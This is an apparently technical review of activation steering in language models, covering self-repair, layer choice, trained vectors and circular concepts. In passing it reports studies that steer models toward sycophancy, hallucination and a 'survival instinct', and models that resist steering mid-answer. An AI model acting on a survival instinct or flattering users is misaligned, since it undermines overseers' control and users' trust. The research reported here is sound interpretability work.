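*Stories in Space* concludes that later layers corrected the single-layer edit, but it reports only probe scores, and a lower score doesn't show that those layers removed the added vector. Each layer has its own probe. If the probe direction at layer 12 is nearly perpendicular to the one at layer 9, the score at layer 12 can look normal while the vector is still in the residual stream. Subtracting the unsteered activation from the steered one at each layer would show how much of the vector remained.

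The multi-layer result also has more than one explanation. Steering eight layers adds eight vectors, so the total push is larger, and some of those vectors are added at later layers than in the original edit. The paper doesn't compare the eight-layer edit with a much stronger edit at one layer or with an edit at layer 14 alone. The four-layer emotion edit by Wang, Dang and colleagues has the same problem.

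Steering with a difference of means did work at a single layer in *Stories in Space*, so the later layers don't cancel every push towards happiness. Its largest effect on the target concept was smaller than that of the probe directions across several layers, but it affected other concepts less. One possible reason the probe directions needed several layers is that some of the probe's weights only cancel noise, as in the Gaussian example, and the later layers make little use of that part of the direction.

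An edit can persist through later layers without being effective. In Whisper, an edit that changed the speaker's apparent sex survived to the last layer but barely affected the error rate.

### Self-repair

*Stories in Space* calls this fading "self-repair", a term for later parts of a model compensating for a change to an earlier part. The idea comes from experiments that removed components instead of adding vectors. Switching off a component that contributed to an answer hurt the answer less than researchers expected, because other components changed their contributions. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) note in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that researchers have seen this repeatedly, but that the most systematic study found it noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

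Ahmad and colleagues propose that what looks like repair is often a component doing what it always does. They vary the strength λ of a signal and measure the response of a later component r, which often follows a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is a constant and γ_r is how much the response changes with the signal. A "counterweight" is a component that opposes the signal in proportion to the signal's strength. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, so the component appears to have compensated for the loss.

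This straight-line rule held for 68 of 81 later directions in four models judging factual statements. In GPT-2 Small, when the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, it held for seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could affect, and all seven were counterweights.

If later components oppose steering vectors in the same way, part of the edit should always remain. For example, if three components each cancel 25% of the original edit, a quarter remains at any coefficient, and doubling the coefficient doubles that remainder. An edit along a direction that no component opposes wouldn't shrink in this way. That difference would explain why one happiness vector worked and another didn't, but *Stories in Space* doesn't identify any components that cancelled the edit.

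Repair may also involve many layers. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) found that models' recovery from corrupted text builds up gradually in the residual stream. In a small model, switching off half or all of the eight attention heads in one layer left accuracy close to normal, on average across layers. The model appeared to rely increasingly on the uncorrupted tokens. This suggests that an edit at only a few tokens could be easier to undo than one at every token, although corrupted text and added vectors may not behave alike.

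Steered models can also correct themselves partway through an answer. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examined 146 cases in which a steered model began off topic and then returned to the question while the steering was still active. Internal features associated with self-correction were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in ordinary correct answers, and still 2.1 times as active after the correction. This kind of correction differs from repair across layers because the model can respond to words it has already written. A test that scores only the first few words would miss the correction and overstate how much the steering changed the full answer.

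### One trained vector at each layer

Later layers can build on an early edit, but they can also weaken it. Editing at a later layer reduces this weakening but leaves few layers to turn the edit into a broader change. The best layer to edit should therefore depend on how later layers respond to the particular vector.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tested how much a trained vector can achieve at a single layer in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a separate vector for each layer by reinforcement learning and left the rest of the model unchanged. The model attempted each maths problem 16 times, and training adjusted the vector to make correct solutions more likely.

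They tested the vectors on six maths benchmarks, first sampling each token at random according to the model's probabilities, then always taking the most likely token (greedy decoding). The table gives the average scores in per cent, with layers counted from zero.

| Set-up | Qwen, sampling | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampling | Llama, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
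| Vector at the first layer | 35.1 | 37.4 | 21.0 | 23.6 |
| Vector at the best layer | 40.1 (layer 16) | 43.9 (layer 15) | 24.7 (layer 9) | 26.6 (layer 10) |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Training the whole model | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

With sampling, the best single vector recovered 87% of the gain from training the whole model in Qwen and 88% in Llama. Vectors trained together at every layer did slightly better, scoring 42.9 in Qwen and 25.8 in Llama. A vector at one layer can therefore be enough to change performance a lot, and at many layers it works nearly as well as at the best one. Even a vector at Qwen's first layer recovered about 70% of the gain.

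Some of this gain comes from making the model's choices less random. Without any steering, greedy decoding raised Llama's score from 11.7 to 21.5, about the same gain as a trained vector at the first layer produced with sampling. Under greedy decoding, the best single vector still recovered 90% of the remaining gain in Qwen and 74% in Llama. The vector at Llama's last layer recovered almost none of it.

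The best layers in the table lie between the two ends, which fits the trade-off between early and late edits. But depth alone wouldn't predict Qwen's drop after layer 22. With sampling, it scored 35.5 at layer 22, about 21 at layers 23 and 24, and 38.2 at layer 25. Sinii and colleagues traced the drop to the normalisation at the start of layer 25, and adding a trained vector just after this step largely restored the score.

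### What a late edit can still do

A vector added at the last layer can act only by directly changing the scores of the next tokens. In Qwen, the trained vector mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the solution. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without any steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the word was "Step", and adding it to the prompt worked better than the vector under greedy decoding. These edits seem to start the model on a more useful kind of answer rather than give it new mathematical ability.

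Moving the edit back by one layer, so that only the final layer came after it, raised the score with sampling from 29.4 to 36.9 in Qwen and from 14.7 to 20.1 in Llama. In Qwen, the increase came mostly through the final layer's MLP and depended little on changing which tokens the attention heads used. The vector also favoured words about the process of solving a problem, such as "calculations" instead of "solution".

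Experiments on whether models can report changes to their own activations show a similar limit on late edits. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (first published in 2025), Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. The injected vector for a word was the model's activation for "Tell me about {word}" minus the average activation for other words. A trial counted as a success only if the model's answer was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly.

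In Claude Opus 4.1, success peaked about two thirds of the way through the model, at roughly 20% of trials. Injecting the vector at a later layer sometimes made the model mention the concept without reporting an injection, or report it only after using the word. With "amphitheaters", for example, the model first denied detecting anything, then used the word and corrected itself. A late edit could still affect the model's words, but apparently left too little computation for the model to report the change before using the word.

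The two-thirds figure doesn't apply to steering in general, or even to all introspection tasks. In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model judged whether it had intended a word that the researcher had put into its answer, and the most effective layer was earlier. Lindsey also computed each vector at the layer where it was injected, so the peak depends on the quality of the vector at that layer as well as on how later layers processed it.

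*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) objects that an injection may simply make a model more likely to answer "yes". This is a serious problem for tests that ask only whether something was injected, but less so for Lindsey's result, because the model also had to name the concept, and the same injections didn't increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions.

### Why a trained vector can work where a probe's direction fades

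Sinii and colleagues also tracked how trained vectors changed as they passed through later layers. At each later layer, they subtracted the unsteered activation from the steered one and compared this shift with the vector trained for that layer. In Qwen, the shift from the layer 14 vector had a cosine of 0.53 with the vector trained for layer 15, but only 0.11 with the one for layer 20. By layer 20, the shift pointed in a mostly different direction from the vector trained there.

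By the output, however, edits from different layers had similar effects. The average final shifts from any two layers before the last had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, while the last layer's vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.21 to the others. An edit can therefore turn away from its original direction and still change the output in the intended way, so a drop in its probe score after a few layers doesn't by itself show that steering has failed.

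Training can find such an edit because it adjusts the vector according to the model's final answer, which reflects anything later in the model that normalises or counteracts the edit. Training a probe doesn't take these later effects into account.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the later layers pass on 90% of a push along the first but only 5% of a push along the second. If the second number is easier to read, a probe might find the direction (0.1, 0.99). The effect of adding it is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.14. Training a vector on the model's output would favour (1, 0), whose effect is 0.9. Training can also set the vector's length, so a trained vector may work partly because its length is better.

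Wang and Veitch's result for attention heads supports this explanation, since trained edits often worked at heads where the difference of means had little effect. But training a vector by reinforcement learning requires many generated answers, so it loses the recipe's main practical advantage. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* shows what editing a layer can achieve with a suitable vector, but a probe direction may not have the same effect at that layer.

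A probe can still help choose a successful edit at one layer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used a probe to read the likely answer class from the activations of Pythia-1.4B, then steered at the same layer from the class the model had given towards the class the probe had read. The steering vector was half as long as the activation. In the fully trained model, this raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3% on 400 trials.

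At an early stage of training, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%. Steering at one layer was enough to change the answer, but the probe often picked the wrong class to steer towards. When the researchers steered towards the correct class instead, they fixed 239 of 298 wrong answers, compared with 56 when they followed the probe.

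## Choosing the layer and checking the choice

The best layer to steer depends on the concept, the vector and the outcome measured, so the most direct way to find it is to steer at every layer and compare the results. This takes many runs, and researchers have proposed several measures that rank layers before any steering.

### Steering at every layer

A full sweep tries every combination of layer and coefficient on a validation set, a group of examples kept apart for choosing settings. The researcher picks the best combination and reports its score on a separate test set. *Where to Steer* (2026) proposes choosing a layer for each input and compares this method with using the single best layer found by a sweep.

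Hundia and colleagues tried 22 layers and five coefficients, or 110 runs for each behaviour in each model. With multiple-choice questions, the model only has to choose a letter. With free text, 110 runs on 32 validation prompts produce 3,520 responses that a judge model has to score.

When so many settings are tried, the best score is also partly luck. If all 110 settings had a true success rate of 50% and their errors were independent, the best one would score about 68% on 50 validation questions. In practice, all settings are tested on the same questions, so the effect is smaller. A separate test set gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen layer's success rate, but another layer may still be better.

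A sweep can also leave out the best layer. Hundia and colleagues covered layers 10 to 31 because earlier studies had found steering weaker elsewhere. But Bajwa and Poesio steered sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the three models Hundia and colleagues used, and found the strongest effect on a yes/no question at layers 6–10.

### Ranking layers by d′

Hundia and colleagues choose the layer using the discriminability index, d′, computed along the difference of means. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* had used d′ to predict which datasets would steer well at one fixed layer.

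At each layer, let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average activations with and without the concept, v = μ₊ − μ₋ the steering vector, and μ the point halfway between the averages. The position of an activation a along the vector is

κ(a) = 2 (a − μ)·v / ‖v‖²

The factor of 2 places μ₋ at −1 and μ₊ at +1. Writing κ₊ and κ₋ for the positions of the two groups,

d′ = |mean(κ₊) − mean(κ₋)| / √(½(var(κ₊) + var(κ₋)))

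The top of this fraction is always 2, so d′ rises as the positions within each group become less spread out.

Suppose the activations with the concept are (3, 2) and (5, 0), and those without it are (−1, 0) and (1, 2). The averages are (4, 1) and (0, 1), so v = (4, 0) and μ = (2, 1). For the activation (3, 2), κ = 2 × (1 × 4 + 1 × 0) / 16 = 0.5. For the other three, κ is 1.5, −1.5 and −0.5. The variance of κ is 0.25 in each group, so d′ = 2/√0.25 = 4.

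At another layer, the positions might be 0.9 and 1.1 with the concept, and −1.1 and −0.9 without it. The variance within each group is 0.01, and d′ is 20. A probe could classify all four examples correctly at both layers, even though d′ differs between the layers.

d′ also has the advantage of measuring separation along the vector that the researcher will add. A trained probe can instead use a direction that mainly cancels noise, as in the Gaussian example, so it can be accurate at a layer where the difference of means is a poor steering vector. Growth in activation length doesn't affect d′, because doubling every activation doubles both the gap and the spread.

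But d′ still measures only how well a layer's activations separate the two groups, not what later layers do with them, so it could be high at a layer where an edit comes too late. It is also inflated, because the vector partly fits the noise in its examples and d′ is computed on those same examples. If all 4,096 numbers in an activation varied equally and independently, 300 examples per group would give a d′ of about 5 even with no real difference between the groups. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the inflation is smaller, and computing d′ on fresh pairs would largely remove it.

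Other methods also choose layers from the geometry of the activations. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses each steering vector as a classifier and steers at every layer where the classifier's F1 score exceeds 0.7. F1 combines the share of positive examples the classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Like accuracy, F1 has a maximum, so it is better for ruling out poor layers than for ranking good ones. Dang and Ngo select the layers where the two groups' average projections have opposite signs. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that agreement between difference vectors indicated layers where steering worked well.

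### How well d′ chooses a layer

Hundia and colleagues tested d′ on five behaviours in three models (Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B). On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest d′ recovered a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement and took 5 runs. Trying the three layers with the highest d′ and keeping the one that did best on validation recovered 97% and took 15 runs, compared with 110 for the full sweep.

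Some of the chosen layers were poor, which the medians don't show. Steering Gemma towards hallucination raised the share of matching answers from 32% to 72% at the layer with the highest d′, but to 96% at the best layer. Steering Llama towards sycophancy lowered the share from 86% to 82% at the chosen layer, but raised it to 88% at the best layer. Each test set had only 50 questions, so the drop from 86% to 82% is a difference of two answers.

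The main comparison is between choosing the layer by d′ and running a full sweep. It shows that d′ saves most of the work of a sweep, but not how much better d′ is than a simpler rule, such as using a fixed middle layer or the layer with the most accurate probe.

For free text, Hundia and colleagues had each model answer the same prompts under two system prompts, one asking for the behaviour and one for its opposite. They used three methods to build vectors from 128 pairs, and choosing the layer by d′ worked better for some methods than for others. The table gives the median share of the best layer's improvement that the chosen layer achieved.

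| Activations used for the vector | Layer with highest d′ | Best of the three highest |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Even with the average over the response, the layer with the highest d′ was sometimes a poor choice. Steering at that layer raised Llama's survival instinct score from 0.23 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while steering at the best layer raised it to 0.76. In Qwen, steering at the chosen layer lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.35, though no layer raised it above 0.45.

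Hundia and colleagues also tested whether κ could replace the judge. They ran each steered output through the model again without steering and checked whether the output's activation had a positive κ. On multiple-choice questions, the sign of κ agreed almost perfectly with the model's answers for three behaviours, whose highest d′ was between about 5 and 10. Agreement was close to chance for survival instinct and sycophancy, whose highest d′ was between 1.7 and 2.5. Yet steering still raised the share of sycophantic answers in Gemma from 54% to 76%. A low d′ is therefore a reason to distrust κ as a check on single outputs, but it does not prove that steering will fail. In free text, κ was unreliable across behaviours and models, so a person or a judge model still has to read the responses.

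### Choosing by the logit lens

Billa proposes a criterion based on the model's own output matrix. For prompts with a known one-token answer, the logit lens gives an accuracy at each layer ℓ:

A(ℓ) = (prompts whose correct token has the highest score at layer ℓ) / (all prompts)

The researcher steers at the layer where A is highest. Finding that layer takes one run of the model per prompt, plus a multiplication by the output matrix at each layer. Billa estimates that this takes about 10% more compute than a normal run, and about one-thirtieth of the compute needed to test a 32-layer model one layer at a time.

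The test gave Gemma-2-2B five families of prompts, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," and "Paris is the capital of". The table shows how much steering at the layer chosen by each method raised the probability of a target token. The logit-lens choices here exclude the final layer.

| Family | Best layer | Logit lens | Always layer 24 | Most accurate probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
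| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | not tested |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | not tested |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Trained probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. Billa explains that logistic regression can separate almost any two groups when each activation has 2,304 numbers. Choosing the layer with the most accurate probe therefore depends on tiny differences in accuracy. This method failed completely for sequences, but the layer it chose for arithmetic had 87% of the best layer's effect.

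When Billa included the final layer, the layer selected with the logit lens matched or nearly matched the best layer for only four families. For geography, the selected layer was the final one, layer 25, where steering had 0.1% of its effect at the best layer. Excluding the final layer fixed the problem.

The more serious doubt is whether the criterion does much more than select a late layer. Always steering at layer 24 recovered at least 79% of the best effect in every family. Billa also measured how strongly a small random change at each layer altered the output. This measure contains no information about which direction represents the concept, but across all families and layers it correlated with the steering effect about as strongly as the logit lens did (rank correlation −0.71, compared with 0.78). The correlation between the logit lens and steering weakened but persisted after Billa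 controlled for depth. Two of the matches also rest on very little data, since the vectors for analogies and word changes used only three and four examples of the target answer.

The criterion may be more useful for deciding whether to steer a concept at all. Across 24 two-answer concepts, such as Europe or Asia, the peak value of A had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in five models. Some of this correlation comes from concepts where both the peak and the effect were close to zero. Among concepts with a peak above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two small models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three. Billa suggests not expecting an effect if the peak is below 0.05.

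This makes sense for late edits, which pass almost directly into the token scores. If multiplying the vector by the output matrix gives the target token a high score, adding the vector should make that token more likely. For odd and even numbers, A reached 0.27 but steering had almost no effect. The vector for "odd" gave more than 13,000 other tokens a higher score than the word "odd".

The tuned lens, which adds a learned correction to the logit lens, detected answers at earlier layers but didn't lead to better choices of where to steer. The layers chosen with it were worse for four of the five families, and for arithmetic, steering at the chosen layer slightly lowered the target's probability.

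Sycophancy and most other behaviours have no single correct token, so the criterion doesn't apply to them directly. To test refusal, Billa replaced A with a measure of how well the refusal direction separated 40 harmful prompts from 40 harmless ones. That measure rose with the steering effect across eight layers (rank correlation 0.945), but it is closer to d′ than to the logit lens.

### Steering tasks instead of answers

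Using the logit lens to choose a layer can lead to steering at the wrong end of the model when a vector changes the task instead of the answer. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as naming a country's capital. Nadaf recorded activations after 15 examples with correct answers and after 15 with wrong ones, then used the difference between the two means as the vector.

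In Llama-3.1-8B, several of these vectors worked best at layers 2–8, while the correct answers appeared in the logit lens only at layers 28–32. Adding the vector for capitals at layer 4 produced up to 88% correct answers. Without steering, the correct capital was among the logit lens's ten highest-scoring tokens for at most 5.6% of prompts, at layer 32. Choosing the layer by the logit lens would have put the vector at the end of the model, with no later layers to compute the capital.

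Successful steering barely changed these readings in Llama, where the answer still reached the top ten for at most 7.8% of prompts, but in Mistral a vector for the colours of objects raised that share from 1.2% to 91.8%. Nadaf takes the Llama result as a sign that the vectors work like instructions for later layers. Even vectors with more than 90% steering accuracy mostly favoured unrelated tokens when multiplied by the output matrix.

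Part of the gap in Llama may come from the scoring. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's next-token scores, so the capital would show up there if it were the next word. The steering test seems to have accepted the capital anywhere in the first five tokens, and the model may have written other words first. The range of layers 2–8 is also uncertain. Nadaf copied activations between runs to locate the effect and found it at layers 12–18, which Nadaf describes as overlapping with the best steering layers.

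Steering and the logit lens both worked in 58 of 72 combinations of task and model, only steering worked in 10, and only the logit lens worked in 3. A poor logit lens reading is therefore weak evidence that a task can't be steered. Billa's criterion is suitable for choosing a layer when the vector raises the score of one known token near the output. Nadaf's results are a reason not to use it for vectors that need many later layers.

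### Choosing several layers

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, argue that steering one layer has limited effect. To avoid testing every combination of layers, their method gives each layer a score and steers at the highest-scoring ones:

S = D + C

D measures how well the two groups of activations separate, and C measures how consistently the differences within each pair point along the steering vector. Both use activations that the researcher has already recorded, so calculating them takes almost no extra compute.

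*Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* tested LayerNavigator on yes/no questions about six traits. The table gives the average probability (%) of the answer that matched the trait. For comparison, the "strongest" columns use the layers with the largest individual steering effects on the test questions, which a researcher couldn't know in advance.

| Layers steered | Llama-3-8B, LayerNavigator | Llama-3-8B, strongest | Aya-Expanse-8B, LayerNavigator | Aya-Expanse-8B, strongest |
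|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| 1 | 81.2 | 85.3 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| 2 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| 3 | 86.4 | 82.0 | 86.8 | 89.2 |

With one layer, LayerNavigator achieved about half of the possible gain in Llama and very little of it in Aya. With three layers, it did well in Llama but lost its small gain in Aya. Among the Aya questions that still had room to improve, three-layer steering made the matching answer less likely for three of the six traits.

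The layers that steer best individually can work badly together. In Llama, steering the top three layers was less effective than steering the top one, probably because the combined push was too strong. Each layer received its vector with a coefficient of 1, and the vectors from effective layers were similar, with an average cosine of 0.65. The sum of three equally long vectors with that cosine is about 2.6 times as long as each vector. Comparing different numbers of layers therefore requires adjusting the strength. In a second set of tests, the study divided each coefficient by the square root of the number of layers, but with three such vectors this would still leave a combined push about 1.5 times as long as a single vector.

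Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, compared LayerNavigator's top layer with the best layer found by brute-force search. For difference-of-means vectors on three traits in three models, the two were within two layers of each other in eight of the nine cases and 23 layers apart in the ninth. Small changes to the wording of the training questions, designed to weaken steering, also moved LayerNavigator's choice. The maximum shift is 17 positions in the abstract, but the detailed results include average shifts of 20 and 21.

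### A worked protocol

Suppose a researcher wants to make a 32-layer model less sycophantic and has 400 contrastive pairs. A reasonable split is 300 pairs for building vectors, 50 for validation and 50 for the final test. The researcher also needs conversations on other subjects and in another format that are not used to choose the settings.

The shortlist can be the three layers with the highest d′, plus an early layer and a middle one, such as layers 8 and 16. The extra layers are a precaution, because d′ doesn't measure what later layers do and Hundia and colleagues didn't test it below layer 10. If d′ is low at every layer, the pairs may differ in too many unrelated ways, or the concept may not be a single direction. If d′ is already high at the first layer, the pairs probably differ in particular words.

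The researcher then scales each vector to 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the average activation length at its layer. The LessWrong post *calibrating activation vectors using norm* argues that ignoring differences in activation length between layers has led to failed steering and gibberish. Bajwa and Poesio instead scale each direction by the gap between the two groups. This helps when comparing ways of estimating a direction, but it doesn't suit random controls, because the groups hardly differ along a random direction and closing the gap between them could require a very large vector.

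#### Tuning

Five layers at four strengths give 20 settings. Running each setting on 50 validation prompts produces 1,000 replies, while testing all 32 layers would produce 6,400. A judge scores each reply for sycophancy and fluency, and the researcher drops any setting where more than about a tenth of the replies are not fluent. Hundia and colleagues used a similar filter because a judge can mistake nonsense for the target behaviour, for example by scoring it as hallucination.

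A real effect should usually appear at neighbouring layers and over a range of strengths. One good setting surrounded by poor ones, as in Bajwa and Poesio's arithmetic test, may be due to chance. If the text becomes incoherent before sycophancy changes, the vector is probably disturbing something else the model needs. If even a 40% edit changes nothing, later layers may not use that direction, or the edit may be made at too late a layer.

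#### Random directions and prompting

The researcher runs the chosen setting on the test prompts and compares it with random directions of the same length at the same layer. If the vector had no special effect, it would beat all of 19 random directions only one time in 20. Random directions are a lenient control because activations barely vary along most of them. A stricter control is to shuffle the "sycophantic" and "candid" labels and recompute the difference of means, because the resulting vector follows the activations' usual variation. If these controls reduce sycophancy about as much as the real vector, as random edits did for Genadi and colleagues in Llama-3.2-3B, the effect probably comes from disturbing the model in general.

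The researcher should also compare steering with a plain instruction not to defer to the user, because steering methods have done worse than prompting on AxBench. The comparison matters especially when the vector comes from prompts, as in the free-text experiments by Hundia and colleagues, because the system prompts may already control the behaviour well enough. If the instruction works better and does less damage, there is little practical reason to steer. Steering may still be worth testing together with the instruction, or on conversations where users try to talk the model out of following it.

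#### Damage to the text and to other abilities

Perplexity is a quick check on fluency. It measures how surprising the text is to another language model. A value of 20 means that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens at each step. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* counted a rise of more than 100 as a severe failure. Perplexity can miss problems, because a reply that repeats one phrase is easy to predict and a reply that ignores the question can still be fluent, so the researcher should also have a judge score relevance and read some of the replies.

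Billa measured side effects by how much steering changed the next-token probabilities on 50 unrelated prompts. Across 27 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, longer vectors almost always changed them more (rank correlation 0.96). This is a reason to choose the weakest edit that works. A drop in accuracy on ordinary arithmetic or factual questions would show that the edit damages abilities the researcher wanted to keep.

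The test for sycophancy also needs cases where the user is right, because the edit may reduce agreement in general, as Buchan's vector did.

#### Free text and unfamiliar data

A multiple-choice result may not carry over to the model's free replies. The model might choose the candid option but still flatter the user in its explanation, or the vector might favour the letter "A" whatever the option says. If the multiple-choice score improves but the rating of free replies doesn't, the researcher has changed only how the model answers the test.

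The value of the final test also depends on how much its data differ from the examples used to build the vector. Bajwa and Poesio built their high-stakes directions from single synthetic requests and tested them on real conversations with several turns, which changes both the subject and the format. For sycophancy, they moved from subjects such as geography to arithmetic but kept the same template, so a vector that depends on the template could still pass. A request for feedback on a poor business plan would be a more informative test. If the effect disappears there, the vector probably depends on the format of the examples, and collecting more varied pairs will probably help more than trying more layers.

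## Concepts that take up more than one dimension

If steering fails at every layer and strength, the assumption that the concept is a single direction (assumption 1) may be wrong. The concept may need several dimensions. It may have its own direction, but one that overlaps with those of other concepts, because the model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. The model may also store the concept in a vector's length instead of its direction, or store it more than once. Each of these affects steering differently, and choosing a better layer may not help with any of them.

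### Days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the days of the week and the months of the year lie in order around circles in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features, then grouped features that pointed in similar directions. They searched the resulting 1,000 groups in GPT-2 for what they call irreducible features.

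A feature is irreducible if no shift or rotation of its coordinates splits it into two parts that vary independently, or into two parts that are never active together. A feature for latitude and longitude might split in the first way, and one for breeds of dog in the second. A unit circle can't be split in either way. Its coordinates depend on each other, so if the first is 1, for example, the second must be 0. Engels and colleagues found few irreducible features that they could interpret, and they don't know whether few exist or their method missed them.

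Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Thursday is then at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). Moving Monday to Thursday requires adding (−1.90, 0.43), but moving Friday to Thursday requires adding (0, 0.87). Adding the Monday-to-Thursday vector to Friday gives (−2.80, 0), which is almost three times as far from the centre as any day, in the direction halfway between Thursday and Friday.

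No added vector can produce "three days later". Monday needs (−1.90, 0.43) to become Thursday, while Friday needs (1.90, 0.43) to become Monday. The average displacement over the whole week is zero, because every day occurs once as a starting point and once as a destination. A difference of means between "three days later" and the original days would therefore be the zero vector. A rotation by θ = 3 × 360/7, or about 154 degrees, works for every day:

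(x, y) → (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ)

Although a single vector can't advance the day, it can make the answer Thursday. Subtracting the average of the other six days from Thursday gives (−1.05, 0.51), which points from the centre towards Thursday. Adding this vector with a coefficient of 2 leaves every day closer in angle to Thursday than to any other day, although Friday ends up about three times as far from the centre as it should be.

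Engels and colleagues acknowledge that a circle is still linear in a wider sense, because it lies in a plane. A linear probe with two outputs can read it, and multiplying by a matrix can rotate it. The circle is evidence against the claim that every concept has only one dimension, but not against linear methods in general.

#### What the model does with the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. The researchers moved the starting day to another point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation.

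The model therefore gets the starting day from the position on the circle, but it might not add days by rotating that position. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. It treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 to February.

To test this, they copied part of the activation from a month question into an addition prompt. In more than 60% of cases, the model then gave the predicted sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month. Sums that lead to the same month, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers after copying. If the model had rotated a circle of months, the two sums would have ended at the same point.

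Feucht and colleagues also steered a model well with probe directions. They trained linear probes on ordinary sums to read the sine and cosine of the sum for several periods, including 2, 5 and 10. Changing those readings at layer 18 changed the model's answers to questions about days, months and hours, though the probes had not been trained on such questions. The edit used two directions for each period, not one direction in total, and the researchers had to make the new values ten times larger than the originals.

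### Following the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of steering Llama-3.1-8B from one day to another at layer 28. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. One method followed this curve, and the other took the straight line between two averages.

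Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability moved first to Tuesday and then to Wednesday. Along straight lines, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint, tokens unrelated to days sometimes became more likely than any single day.

Wurgaft and colleagues scored each path by how far the model's outputs were from those it gives without steering. The score for days was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Across days, months, letters and ages, the curve's score was lower by an average factor of 2.8.

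Both paths begin and end at the same activations, so the curve is better only in between. Someone who wants the model to answer "Thursday" can steer directly to the average activation for Thursday. The curve is more useful for reaching intermediate values, for example to raise the model's estimate of a person's age by a few years.

Days of the week may have no meaningful values between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and moved the activation for the day around the curve in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. It changed more smoothly when they steered at layer 28, probably because few layers remained to process the edit. The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues found may therefore depend on steering near the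 output.

Engels and colleagues suggested that the space between days might represent time, because "very late on Monday" lay slightly closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" did. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

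Steering halfway to the next day also changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Steering the same distance along a direction outside the plane of the circle moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Time of day therefore seems to have its own direction.

Gupta and colleagues found that, in web text, the preceding words shifted the representations of all seven days in roughly the same way. After they removed this common shift, the spread around each day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. The vector from Monday to Thursday should therefore be similar in different texts, so ordinary vector addition should work across them if the researcher knows that the starting day is Monday.

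These results may not apply to every curve, because days are discrete and the step-like response comes partly from changes in the scores of the day names. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

### More concepts than dimensions

Even when every concept is a single direction, steering has unavoidable side effects if the model represents more independent concepts than there are numbers in its activations. With two numbers, for example, three concepts can't all be at right angles to one another. Their directions could be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), each 120 degrees from the others. Adding (1, 0) raises the first concept's score by 1 and lowers each of the others by 0.5. Subtracting the other two directions also gives (1, 0), so the vector alone doesn't show whether one concept has increased or two have decreased.

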